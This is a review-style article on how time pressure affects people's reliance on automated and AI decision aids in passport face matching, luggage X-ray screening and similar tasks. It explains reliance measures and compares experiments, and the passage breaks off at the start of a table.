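# Time pressure and reliance on automated and AI decision aids

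## What counts as time pressure, and how is reliance on a decision aid measured?

A decision aid is a rule-based or AI system that recommends an answer, which a person may accept or reject. Examples include face-matching software at passport control and programs that mark suspicious objects in X-rayed baggage or estimate how many of the cells in a tissue image are cancerous. Organisations usually leave the final decision to a person because the aid makes mistakes that someone should catch. Catching them takes time, and many people who work with decision aids have little of it. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore studied whether people follow a decision aid more often when they are short of time, and whether they also accept more of its mistakes. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers define time pressure and measure reliance.

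At passport control, for example, officers have target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). In that time an officer handles the document, may ask a question or two, and compares the traveller with a photograph that may be several years old. A screen shows whether a face-matching system has classified the two faces as the same person or different people. Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people suppose, and the average person gets 20 to 30 per cent of pairs wrong on standard tests. Many of the best systems perform about as well as expert examiners. An officer who accepts every result will therefore let through the occasional impostor the system misses, but overruling the system freely will mostly add new errors.

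### Ways of shortening the time

A person is under time pressure when they have less time to make a decision than they would otherwise take, or when something makes them feel as if they do. Experimenters and employers create time pressure in several ways.

A response deadline requires people to answer within a set time. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which a moving bar above two faces showed how much of a 6- or 15-second window remained. The shorter window hurt performance only when people had to check details such as age, height or address besides comparing the faces.

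An exposure limit removes the evidence after a set time. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. Very short exposures reduce accuracy. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which people judged about 60 per cent of pairs correctly after seeing them for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 per cent after 2 seconds.

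Bindemann and colleagues imposed neither limit. Each pair of faces stayed on screen until the participant answered. Below the faces, a needle moved between a green and a red zone, depending on whether the participant's average pace met a target of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair, and a row of small figures showed how many people remained in the queue. Participants were asked only to bring the needle back into the green by the end of each block of 40 pairs, so they could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time on easy ones.

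A fixed session is similar but has an end, for example ten minutes for the whole set of cases. Hua and colleagues cite research in which an overall limit did more damage than a strict limit per trial, even though an overall limit lets people spend more time on the cases that need it.

Finally, a quota sets the required output. Bindemann and colleagues report that border staff in the United Kingdom had to process 95 per cent of European passengers within 25 minutes of arrival. This target does not limit the time spent on any single traveller, and the pressure on an officer depends on how many aircraft have just landed. The Department of Finance's *Audit report of the 2024–25 annual performance statements Department of Home Affairs* (2025) lists an Australian target that average clearance time for air travellers stay the same or improve relative to a rolling average of the past two years, so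 a fast year makes the next year's target harder.

These kinds of time pressure may affect reliance differently. An exposure limit leaves a person with less information about the case, and thinking longer cannot recover what they did not see, so relying on the aid may be reasonable. A timer leaves the evidence available and mainly changes the pace, so a person who stops looking has chosen to stop. A deadline can cut short both looking at the evidence and thinking about it. Under a quota, people also decide which cases to hurry, and an obvious choice is those where an aid has already given an answer.

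A stated time limit may also make no difference, or may hurry people who had time to spare. Hua and colleagues report that participants in untimed face-matching studies take 5 to 6 seconds on average. Participants who worked with the needle took less than 2.5 seconds even when the target allowed 10. The needle may have rushed them, but their photographs were also unusually clear, and the comparison is between different studies. At a real desk, 40 seconds may likewise be plenty of time to check the face but not to do everything else.

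### Following the aid and checking it

Reliance is how far a person's final answer follows the aid's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

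These terms describe a person's answer but not how they reached it. Deference means following a recommendation without checking it, whereas verification means checking the underlying evidence before accepting it. An officer who waves a traveller through on a green light and an officer who compares the faces and then agrees will leave identical records. A researcher has to observe what the officers looked at to tell them apart.

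Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, as when a screener passes a bag because the software didn't draw a box around the knife inside. In a commission error, the person adopts an incorrect output, for example by detaining a traveller the software has wrongly identified as an impostor. A study that counts only accepted recommendations can miss all omission errors unless it treats the absence of a warning as a recommendation. Accepting an incorrect output isn't always evidence of automation bias, since a person can check carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

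### Counting reliance in yes-or-no decisions

In an invented example, an officer judges 100 travellers alone, then judges each one again after seeing the verdict of a system that is correct in 90 of the 100 cases.

| First answer | Aid's verdict | Final answer | Travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 74 |
| wrong | right | right | 10 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | 3 |
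| right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 |

The officer's accuracy rises from 80 to 87 per cent, but accepting every verdict would give 90 per cent (the aid-alone accuracy).

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the aid's, here 91 per cent. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch rate as the number of switches to the aid's answer divided by the number of times the first answer differed from the aid's. The officer disagreed at first 22 times and switched 13 of those times, so the switch rate is 59 per cent.

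The overreliance rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the person follows, here 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent. Underreliance is 6 out of 90, about 7 per cent. Some researchers count more narrowly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes only cases in which the person and the aid initially disagreed, which would give 3 out of 6 for overreliance and 6 out of 16 for underreliance. The narrow overreliance count leaves out the four travellers about whom the officer had already made the same mistake as the system. The advice did not cause those errors, but the officer's job was to catch them. The broad count therefore better measures how many of the aid's mistakes get through, while the narrow count better measures how the advice affected the person.

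A negative consultation is a correct first answer that the person overturns after wrong advice. The table contains three, which is 3 per cent of all travellers, 30 per cent of the aid's mistakes, and 50 per cent of the cases where one could have happened. Published rates also depend on the choice of denominator. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7 per cent among pathology experts, but they divided by all aided estimates, so their figure is a poor guide to how often the experts gave in when the AI was wrong.

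Agreement alone cannot show overreliance, because people ought to agree with a good aid most of the time. Take two more officers, both of whom agree with the same system on 90 of 100 travellers. One checks every case and rejects only the 10 wrong verdicts. The other rejects ten verdicts at random. On average, this second officer rejects nine correct verdicts and one wrong one, so follows the system in nine of its ten mistakes and has an accuracy of 82 per cent. The officers' overreliance rates are therefore 0 and 90 per cent. A rise in agreement under time pressure may mean that people are using the aid better or worse.

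Counts of switches need similar care, because hurried first answers are usually worse and so can disagree with the aid more often. Suppose an officer with plenty of time disagrees with the aid on 20 cases in 100 and switches on 10, but under pressure disagrees on 30 and switches on 15. The number of switches has risen by half, but the officer still switches in half of the disagreements. Hua and colleagues count changed decisions as a share of all trials, and acknowledge that their hurried participants had more opportunities to change. Dividing by disagreements removes most of this problem, but hurried people also get some easy pairs wrong, and they are easily persuaded to change those answers. The broad overreliance rate has a related weakness. A hurried officer who never looked at the system's answers would still share more of its mistakes, simply by making more mistakes.

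### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a pathologist first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60 per cent, and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The average weight is about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

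The formula can give weights below 0 or above 1, and sometimes no weight at all. A final estimate of 70 gives 1.5, because the pathologist has overshot the advice, and a final estimate of 30 gives −0.5, because they have moved away from it. If the first estimate was already 60, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When the first estimate is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, someone who moves from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 receives a weight of 3. Researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues note that this can hide the true size of the effect.

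They instead use a normalised version, which divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. In the example, a pathologist who moves towards the advice, from 40 to 45, scores 0.25, and so does one who moves away from it, from 40 to 30.

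Neither version accounts for whether the advice was correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore lists weight of advice and the switch rate among the measures that describe how people rely on an AI, and treats whether they rely on it appropriately as a harder question.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy can fall because people get worse at telling targets from non-targets or because they lean more towards one answer. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity, separately from the leaning, called response bias. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each see 100 impostors and 100 genuine travellers. Anna flags 80 impostors and 20 genuine travellers, Ben flags 60 and 8, and Carla flags 60 and 40. Ben and Carla both miss 40 impostors, but Ben tells impostors from genuine travellers about as well as Anna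 and wants stronger evidence before he flags anyone, while Carla is worse at telling them apart.

The common index of sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of impostors flagged, the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine travellers flagged, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Anna and Ben each have a d′ of about 1.7, and Carla has a d′ of about 0.5. The index of bias, or criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. It is zero for Anna and Carla and about 0.6 for Ben. Hua and colleagues measure sensitivity by the area under the ROC curve, which uses people's confidence ratings and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

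Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, found that sensitivity and criterion changed separately within one experiment. Eighty students matched faces without a decision aid, using the needle and queue display, with three mismatched pairs in every 40. Sensitivity was lower at time targets of 4 and 2 seconds than at 10, while the criterion did not change reliably with the target. Over the session, accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent on matching pairs and fell from 74 to 53 per cent on mismatched pairs. Sensitivity showed no reliable change, so the students had drifted towards answering "same". An experimenter who always put the hurried block last and looked only at missed mismatches would have attributed that drift to time pressure.

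When someone uses a decision aid, these measures describe the final answers, which come from both the person and the aid. Sensitivity can therefore rise even while the person looks less carefully.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Advice-first studies show the recommendation with the case, while advice-after studies show it only once the person has given an initial answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the advice-after order and four used the advice-first order, with some using both. Researchers need the initial answer to count switches and negative consultations and to compute weight of advice. In an advice-first study they can still report agreement and the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, but they need a comparison with people who did the same task unaided to learn what the advice contributed.

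The advice-first order is nevertheless closer to how some real desks work. AviationPros' *Biometric Fast Pass* describes American airports where cameras match travellers as they walk towards the officer, who sees a green light before they arrive. The trade publication claims that one officer can process up to 20 people a minute, which would leave three seconds for each. This is an industry figure, but an officer working near that rate has no chance to form an answer before seeing the system's.

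Asking people for an initial unaided judgement also changes the task, because it makes them consider the case before they see the advice. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants could not look at the faces again once the system's advice appeared. They could weigh their memory against a system they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, but their switches cannot show whether hurried people skip a check they could have made. The pathology experts gave their unaided estimates at least two weeks before the aided ones, and some of the changes may have occurred only because people are inconsistent when they estimate the same image twice.

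## Do people follow an automated aid more often when time is short?

In experiments published from 2008 onward, the psychologist Stephen Rice and his colleagues found that people followed an automated aid more often when they were hurried, and did better as a result if the aid was highly reliable. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey later asked people to screen X-rays of luggage and found that time pressure never improved performance, even with a highly reliable aid. Both teams had people search images for targets, but the experiments differed in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

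### Target detection with a simulated drone

The series began with a conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) then reported an experiment in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic aid, which classifies what is there and leaves the response to the person. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and how much time participants had to evaluate its recommendations.

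Participants under time pressure were more likely to rely on the aid (Rice's group uses the terms "dependence" and "compliance", both of which mean reliance here). This extra reliance improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance under time pressure got worse when the aid's reliability was low.

The improvement with the good aid is better evidence of increased reliance than the decline with the poor one. People who search faster usually make more mistakes, so time pressure should have lowered participants' scores if they had ignored the aid. Their scores rose instead, most likely because they used the good aid more. With the poor aid, scores may have fallen because participants accepted more wrong recommendations, or just because they searched badly in the time they had.

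### How less time could produce better answers

Rice and Keller found that people tended to follow a highly reliable aid under time pressure but to ignore its recommendations when they had enough time, according to Tunstall and Rice (2013) in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. Under time pressure, people were at least as accurate as the aid would have been alone, but with enough time they were less accurate than the aid.

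An invented example shows how this can happen. A person sees 100 images, each with a recommendation from an aid. Compared with always following the aid, the person gets one more answer right for each wrong recommendation they reject and one fewer for each right recommendation they reject.

| Aid's accuracy | Pace | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations rejected | Final accuracy |
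|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | unhurried | 10 of 95 | 3 of 5 | 88% |
| 95% | hurried | 2 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 94% |
| 60% | unhurried | 6 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 78% |
| 60% | hurried | 1 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 67% |

The better aid gives 95 correct answers and makes five mistakes. The unhurried person catches three of the mistakes and lets two through. The hurried person lets four through, so overreliance doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, but accuracy still rises by six points because the hurried person overturns fewer correct answers. With the poorer aid, much the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by eleven points, because there are 40 mistakes to catch.

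In the same example, someone who accepts every recommendation from the better aid scores exactly 95 per cent. To score 96, they have to reject one more wrong recommendation than right ones, for example two wrong and one right. If hurried participants did exceed the aid's accuracy by more than chance variation would produce, they must still have been looking at the images and overruling the aid when they had good reason to.

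In *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012), Rice and David Trafimow attributed gains of this kind to consistency. A person is inconsistent if they would give a different answer to the same image on another occasion. Someone with time to deliberate may follow the aid on one faint shape and overrule it on the next without any better reason. A deadline could leave time only for a simple rule, such as following the aid unless a target is plainly visible, which a person can apply the same way every time. But consistency is only as useful as the rule, since a person who consistently follows a poor aid will repeat its mistakes.

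Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible way to eliminate underreliance on highly reliable aids. This is safe enough in the laboratory, because the experimenters control how often the aid is right. An employer who shortens decision times assumes that the aid will be as accurate on future cases as it was in testing, and also gives staff less time to notice if it isn't.

### Carrying the habit into a second session

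If people learn under time pressure that following a good aid helps, they might keep following it when they are no longer hurried. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, tested this with 72 students at New Mexico State University. The students searched for targets in two sessions, with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. One group was hurried in both sessions, one in neither, one only in the first, and one only in the second.

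Students who had been under time pressure in the first session performed just as well in the second, whether or not the pressure continued. Those who then had more time to overrule the aid kept complying with it. The researchers attribute this to the students having found that complying improved their scores. If they are right, an organisation could use a deadline to train people to follow an aid, then lift the deadline.

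The groups were small, with about 18 students in each if the researchers divided them evenly, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. The students may also have fallen into a habit of agreeing with the aid, which did them no harm because it was right 95 per cent of the time. A third session with a much worse aid would help to show whether they were acting from habit or had learned that this particular aid deserved to be followed. Students acting from habit should be slower to start overruling the aid once its mistakes became obvious. The difference matters to an organisation that wants staff to catch an aid's failures.

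### Easy and hard targets

Tunstall and Rice varied the difficulty of the search as well as the time pressure. Hurrying helped people less when targets were easy to find than when they were hard to find. Tunstall and Rice suggest that following the aid under time pressure is beneficial only when targets are hard to find, but they report only that it is less beneficial when targets are easy to find, which leaves open a small benefit on easy searches. Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) returned to the subject the following year in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*.

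We would expect a limit like this from the arithmetic above. If a person working alone is right on 75 images in 100 and the aid is right on 95, most of the person's disagreements with the aid are mistakes, so anything that discourages them from overruling it will help. If the target is so conspicuous that the person is right on 98, they have little to gain from the aid. They are also likely to spot the target within a short deadline, so the deadline gives them less reason to consult the aid.

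Hua and colleagues had a similar problem with face matching. In their first experiment, people did so well unaided that the aid could do little to help. The results went in the predicted direction, but the effect of time pressure was not statistically significant. The researchers then switched to a harder set of faces, and the aid improved accuracy most when people had the least time to look.

### Stress without a deadline

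A deadline limits what people can do, but it may also make them anxious, and anxiety alone might push them towards an aid. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tried to separate these two effects in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*. In Rice and Keller's account, as they describe it, time pressure makes people rush their processing of information and decide more intuitively. Stress can affect thinking in a similar way, so McGuire and Bernkopf put people under stress without limiting their time.

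The 80 participants came from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and most were on active military duty. About half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure that exposes people to others' judgement in a situation they can't control. The rest did a harmless version. Cortisol, a stress hormone, and scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose only in the stressed group. All participants then had to work out which of three numbers came next in a sequence. They gave an answer, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them that each of two AI partners was right about 90 per cent of the time, but one was actually right only 60 per cent of the time.

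McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance by the switch rate, which was higher for the better partner. Stress made no reliable difference overall. Among men who had not been told that they would earn money for correct answers, there was a hint that stress made them follow the better partner less often.

This is evidence against the idea that feeling strained is enough to make people defer to a machine. The evidence is modest because the pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting as many people as they had planned, and the finding about men comes from a small subgroup. No group had a deadline, so the study can't show whether time pressure would have increased reliance on the aid in the same task.

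### Luggage screening with 4.5 or 9 seconds

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020; in print 2022) presents the main challenge to the claim that hurrying helps. In two laboratory experiments, participants searched X-ray images of luggage. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had an aid of low reliability. Every participant had 4.5 seconds to inspect each image in one condition and 9 seconds in the other.

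In the first experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the luggage. The shorter inspection time made performance worse whether or not people had an aid. In the second experiment, participants inspected the luggage first, then saw the advice and made their final decision. Here the shorter time hurt only people without an aid. Those with an aid did about as well in 4.5 seconds as in 9, even when the aid's reliability was low.

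Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even though people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rice and Keller had identified the same problem, and a deadline could have reduced it in Berlin by discouraging people from overruling the aid.

Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can protect people from the effects of time pressure, but only if people make their own assessment before they see the advice. They tested the two orders in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the result. The protection also does not show that hurried people became more willing to take advice, since worse first answers would have given the aid more mistakes to correct.

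### Why the experiments disagree

In a later experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag, with an aid on half of the trials. Again they found no evidence that hurried people depended on the aid more. To explain the difference from the earlier American studies, they point out that those studies imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to use the aid. Their own aid was right only 85 per cent of the time, and the task was not very hard.

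The severity of the deadline is a plausible reason. Participants who had 10 seconds took 4.8 seconds on average to reach a correct answer, so many of their searches would have fitted within the 5-second limit. A limit like this cuts slower searches short but usually leaves time for a partial one. With much less time, a person may see almost nothing and have little except the aid to go on. The Berlin participants could choose between a hasty look and the aid's advice, while the American participants may have had to choose between the advice and a guess.

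The aid's reliability is a weaker explanation. Rieger and colleagues suggest that it made sense for their participants not to depend much on the aid, since they were right on 88.3 per cent of bags without it and 86.3 per cent with it. This reasoning fits the participants who had 10 seconds, who were right on 90.4 per cent of bags across aided and unaided trials, well above the aid's 85. But those who had 5 seconds were right on only 83.7 per cent. Accepting every recommendation would have made them slightly more accurate and noticeably better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones (their sensitivity was 1.96, compared with 2.59 for the aid). On Rice and Keller's account, these participants should have relied on the aid more.

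They may not have known it was available. The experimenters warned participants that the aid could miss threats and raise false alarms, and after each block of 60 bags they told participants only what percentage of their own answers had been correct. The aid's false alarms were also conspicuous, since eight of the 37 bags it flagged in each block contained no weapon. A participant who kept searching flagged bags and finding nothing had some reason to discount the next flag, even though the aid missed only one weapon per block. Low reliability cannot explain the earlier luggage experiments, however, because one group in them had a highly reliable aid and still did no better under pressure.

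Task difficulty fits the pattern better. Rieger and colleagues chose images in which the gun or knife was at an easy angle with little covering it, and people found most of the weapons without help. Tunstall and Rice would predict little benefit from a deadline on such a task. A stronger test would use the Berlin procedure with weapons that most people miss and an aid that finds nearly all of them.

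The order of advice does not neatly separate the two groups. Rice and colleagues say their unhurried participants had more time to evaluate the recommendations, which suggests that the advice came before the search ended. If so, their task was more like the first luggage experiment than the second, yet their hurried participants improved with a good aid while Rieger and Manzey's got worse. Order may still affect how much a deadline harms performance.

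Another possible explanation is that some of Rieger and Manzey's participants, who were each tested at both speeds, carried their hurried behaviour into the 9-second condition. Rice's students in the retention study went on complying when they had more time after working under pressure. Similar carryover would shrink any difference in reliance between Rieger and Manzey's two speeds. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2021 experiment each person worked at only one speed and the researchers still found no increase in dependence.

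Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. Rice and Keller compared hurried people who had an aid with unhurried people who had the same aid, and with the aid working alone. Hua and colleagues compared people's answers before and after advice. The same result can make time pressure look helpful in one comparison and harmful in the other. Suppose people working alone are right 80 per cent of the time when unhurried and 70 per cent when hurried, and that with an aid they are right 85 and 82 per cent of the time. The aid adds 5 points for unhurried people and 12 for hurried ones, but hurrying people who have the aid still lowers their accuracy by 3 points.

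Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance. A hurried screener can accept more recommendations and still do worse, if the time limit harms their own search more than the extra agreement helps. The luggage experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that deadlines improve performance than against the claim that they increase reliance. In the 2021 study, the aid did not change the effect of time pressure on accuracy, response time or how much of the image people searched, and Rieger and colleagues inferred from this that dependence had not increased. They did not report how often people's answers matched the aid's at each speed. Measuring this separately for right and wrong recommendations would test the claim about reliance more directly.

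## What do hurried users stop checking?

Final answers do not show whether people checked the aid, so some researchers have recorded what people look at before answering. Rieger and his colleagues tracked how much of an X-ray or medical image people uncovered, and other teams counted how many steps people took to gather information or how often they paid to use a calculator. Hurried people search less, particularly when there is nothing to find. It is harder to tell whether they also do a worse job of checking the aid.

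### Uncovering an image with the mouse

In the mouse-over method, experimenters cover an image and the participant moves a small window across it to see what is underneath. The experimenters measure search by the share of the image that the participant uncovers before answering.

Rieger and colleagues used the method in their 2021 luggage experiment, in which novices had 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Participants first saw the whole X-ray for a fifth of a second, because people normally get a rough impression of a scene that guides where they look next. The image then turned grey except inside a movable window, which covered about 6 per cent of the image, enough to show a whole gun or knife. Each area turned grey again when the window moved away.

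On trials with the aid, a red or green circle appeared before the X-ray, and a frame of the same colour surrounded the image during the search. The aid classified the whole bag without showing where a weapon might be, so users had to search the image to check the classification.

The method records what was visible to participants, but they may not have noticed all of it. Moving a mouse also takes more effort than moving one's eyes, so people may give up sooner than they would at a real screen. The bags did not fill the display, so someone could uncover half of it and still have seen most of a bag. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

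### Shorter searches of harmless bags

Participants uncovered 27 per cent of the image on average when the bag contained a weapon and 47 per cent when it did not. We would expect this if people look in one place after another and stop once they find something. A search of a harmless bag goes on until the person gives up, so a time limit can shorten it more. With 10 seconds, participants uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of the image for harmless bags than for bags with a weapon. With 5 seconds, the difference fell to 16.8 points because they gave up earlier on the harmless bags. The time limit made no reliable difference to how much they uncovered when the bag contained a weapon.

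The hurried participants still missed more weapons. Their accuracy was 9.4 points lower on dangerous bags and 4 points lower on harmless ones. They moved the window faster, uncovering 14.7 per cent of the image per second instead of 11.3, and so had less time to recognise what was in it. Rieger and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier luggage study by McCarley, in which people told to put speed before accuracy inspected less of each image and looked at fewer places, for less time. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reports that research on visual search consistently finds a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Some of the extra misses in Rieger and colleagues' experiment may be searches that ran out of time, since the experimenters counted a missing answer as "no threat".

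Hurried participants also did better where they expected to find a weapon. In each half of the session, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 10 seconds found weapons equally well in every quarter, but those with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual one. Starting with the most likely hiding place is sensible, but a screener who then runs out of time may miss weapons hidden in unusual places.

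These results suggest that time pressure will interfere more with checking an all-clear than with checking a warning. A screener only has to find the weapon to confirm a correct warning, but has to search the whole bag to confirm an all-clear, and the hurried participants cut that kind of search short. Omission errors should therefore be a particular risk.

### Did the aid replace the search?

The aid also shortened searches of harmless bags. Participants uncovered 22 points more for harmless bags than for dangerous ones when they worked alone, and 18 points more when they had the aid. If hurried people had been using the aid as a substitute for searching, this effect should have been larger with 5 seconds than with 10, but it was not reliably larger. With only 45 participants divided between the two time limits, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

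The experiment was also a poor test of how well people checked bags the aid had cleared. The aid missed so few weapons that each participant had only two chances to catch a miss. Rieger and colleagues also analysed the searches by whether the bag contained a weapon, regardless of what the aid had advised. Participants may have skimmed the harmless bags it cleared and carefully searched the ones it wrongly flagged, but averaging the two groups would hide that difference.

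People can also search and still accept a wrong recommendation. In the published averages, participants found about 90 per cent of the weapons with or without this aid, but correctly cleared about 83 per cent of harmless bags with it and 87 per cent without it. The most likely reason is that they accepted some of the aid's false alarms. A person who has uncovered half of a bag and found nothing can't be sure it is safe, so a red frame may be enough to persuade them that it contains a weapon.

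### A more reliable aid

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the mouse-over method with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched simulated medical images for target letters, either alone or with the aid. Everyone worked under both high and low time pressure, which changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other.

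Time pressure lowered sensitivity in people working alone but not in people who had the aid. Both time pressure and the aid reduced how much participants searched. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. Even so, at every level of time pressure, people with the aid had lower sensitivity than the aid would have had on its own.

The users must have overruled the aid on some images, because they would have matched its performance if they had always followed its advice. On balance, overruling it made their answers worse. They seem to have searched too little to check the aid properly, yet sometimes trusted what they had seen over its advice. They would have done better to search more carefully or to skip the search and accept the aid's advice.

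The aid's protection against time pressure is harder to reconcile with the luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2020), in which hurried participants who saw the advice before searching did worse even with a highly reliable aid. A letter in a simulated scan may be easier to recognise at a glance than a knife in a cluttered bag, but neither set of experiments tested this.

### When a shorter search is a better one

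People who search less may have stopped checking, or they may have become more efficient at it. In the 2021 luggage experiment, participants uncovered less of the image (26.1 per cent compared with 29.9) and found the weapon more often when it was in the usual quarter than when it was elsewhere. A screener who looked only in the usual quarter could have found up to 70 per cent of the weapons in that experiment, while one who uncovered the same amount by looking at a randomly chosen quarter would have found about 25 per cent.

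How well a short search works as a check on an aid depends on where the aid makes its mistakes. Looking in the most likely places is a good way to find weapons. But if the software reliably detects weapons there and misses them elsewhere, a screener who looks only in those places will confirm almost all of its all-clears, including the wrong ones.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* offers further evidence that people can search less and decide better. Participants gathered information step by step before choosing a ship. They took about 16 steps on average with a decision aid and 20 without one, and were more accurate with it. But participants who took more steps also tended to be more accurate, even on trials with the aid (the correlation was 0.37). The extra steps may have helped, or more careful people may have both taken more steps and thought harder about what they found.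 The study compared trials with and without an aid, so it does not show whether people search as efficiently when a deadline makes them cut back.

Researchers can get round this problem by giving people a tool that they would use only for checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with advice from an imperfect aid. They could pay to verify the advice with a calculator. When more money depended on the decision, participants were more likely to use the calculator and more likely to reject wrong advice. Calculator use is better evidence of verification than the area of an X-ray that a screener uncovers, because a screener has to look at the X-ray to do the job at all. The experiment varied the stakes, not the time available, but a deadline also gives people a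 reason not to check, since each check uses up time.

### Checking the aid's reasoning

Participants in the same experiment used the calculator less when the aid showed more of its reasoning, and their decisions were no more accurate. Designers often propose such displays, usually calling this transparency, so that people can check how an aid reached its recommendation without redoing the whole task. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether the displays help people who have little time.

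Their participants also chose vehicles for missions, and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the aid's advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe the task in more detail. The participant compares two vehicles on arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Some of these qualities matter more than others on a given mission, and conditions along the route can change the figures. The basic display shows how the aid weighted the three qualities. The fuller display also shows which conditions the aid considered and how it adjusted its figures for them.

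Participants with 12 seconds were less accurate in accepting and rejecting advice and found the work more demanding. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not remove the disadvantage of having less time. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information. This is plausible because the fuller display gives people more to read, and they must still compare it with the map to find a mistake. In a later version of the task, for example, the aid sometimes recommended the wrong vehicle because it had not accounted for rain on the route. Participants could find this error by noticing that a symbol on the map was missing from the aid's graph.

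Accuracy may have fallen under time pressure because people accepted more of the aid's mistakes or because they overruled it more often when it was right. The benefit of the fuller display is easier to break down, and according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, it came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which pooled six experiments with this kind of task. People given the fuller display accepted more right advice and agreed with the aid more in general, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

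If people had used the display mainly to check the aid, they should have caught more of its mistakes. Some may instead have found the advice more convincing because it came with an explanation. They may also have found it easier to follow a correct calculation than to notice what was missing from an incorrect one. Either would be a problem for an organisation that hopes the aid's explanations will make up for short decision times.

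In their new experiments, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also let participants decide on each mission whether to see the fuller display, which included the aid's reasoning. Participants chose it on about 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it, although it appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen.

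### An aid that takes time to use

People can accept a recommendation in a second, but some tools help only those who have time to work with them. Unlike the decision aids discussed so far, a search engine for medical literature returns articles rather than a recommendation, and the clinician has to find the answer in them. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) tested how much such a tool helps people who are short of time.

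Researchers gave 16 clinical questions to 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy. Participants first answered from memory, then answered the same questions again after searching a collection of more than 730,000 articles for up to 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question. Each person worked with all three limits. After each question they rated how adequate the time had been, and the researchers grouped the answers by these ratings.

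| Participants' rating of the time | Right from memory | Right after searching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
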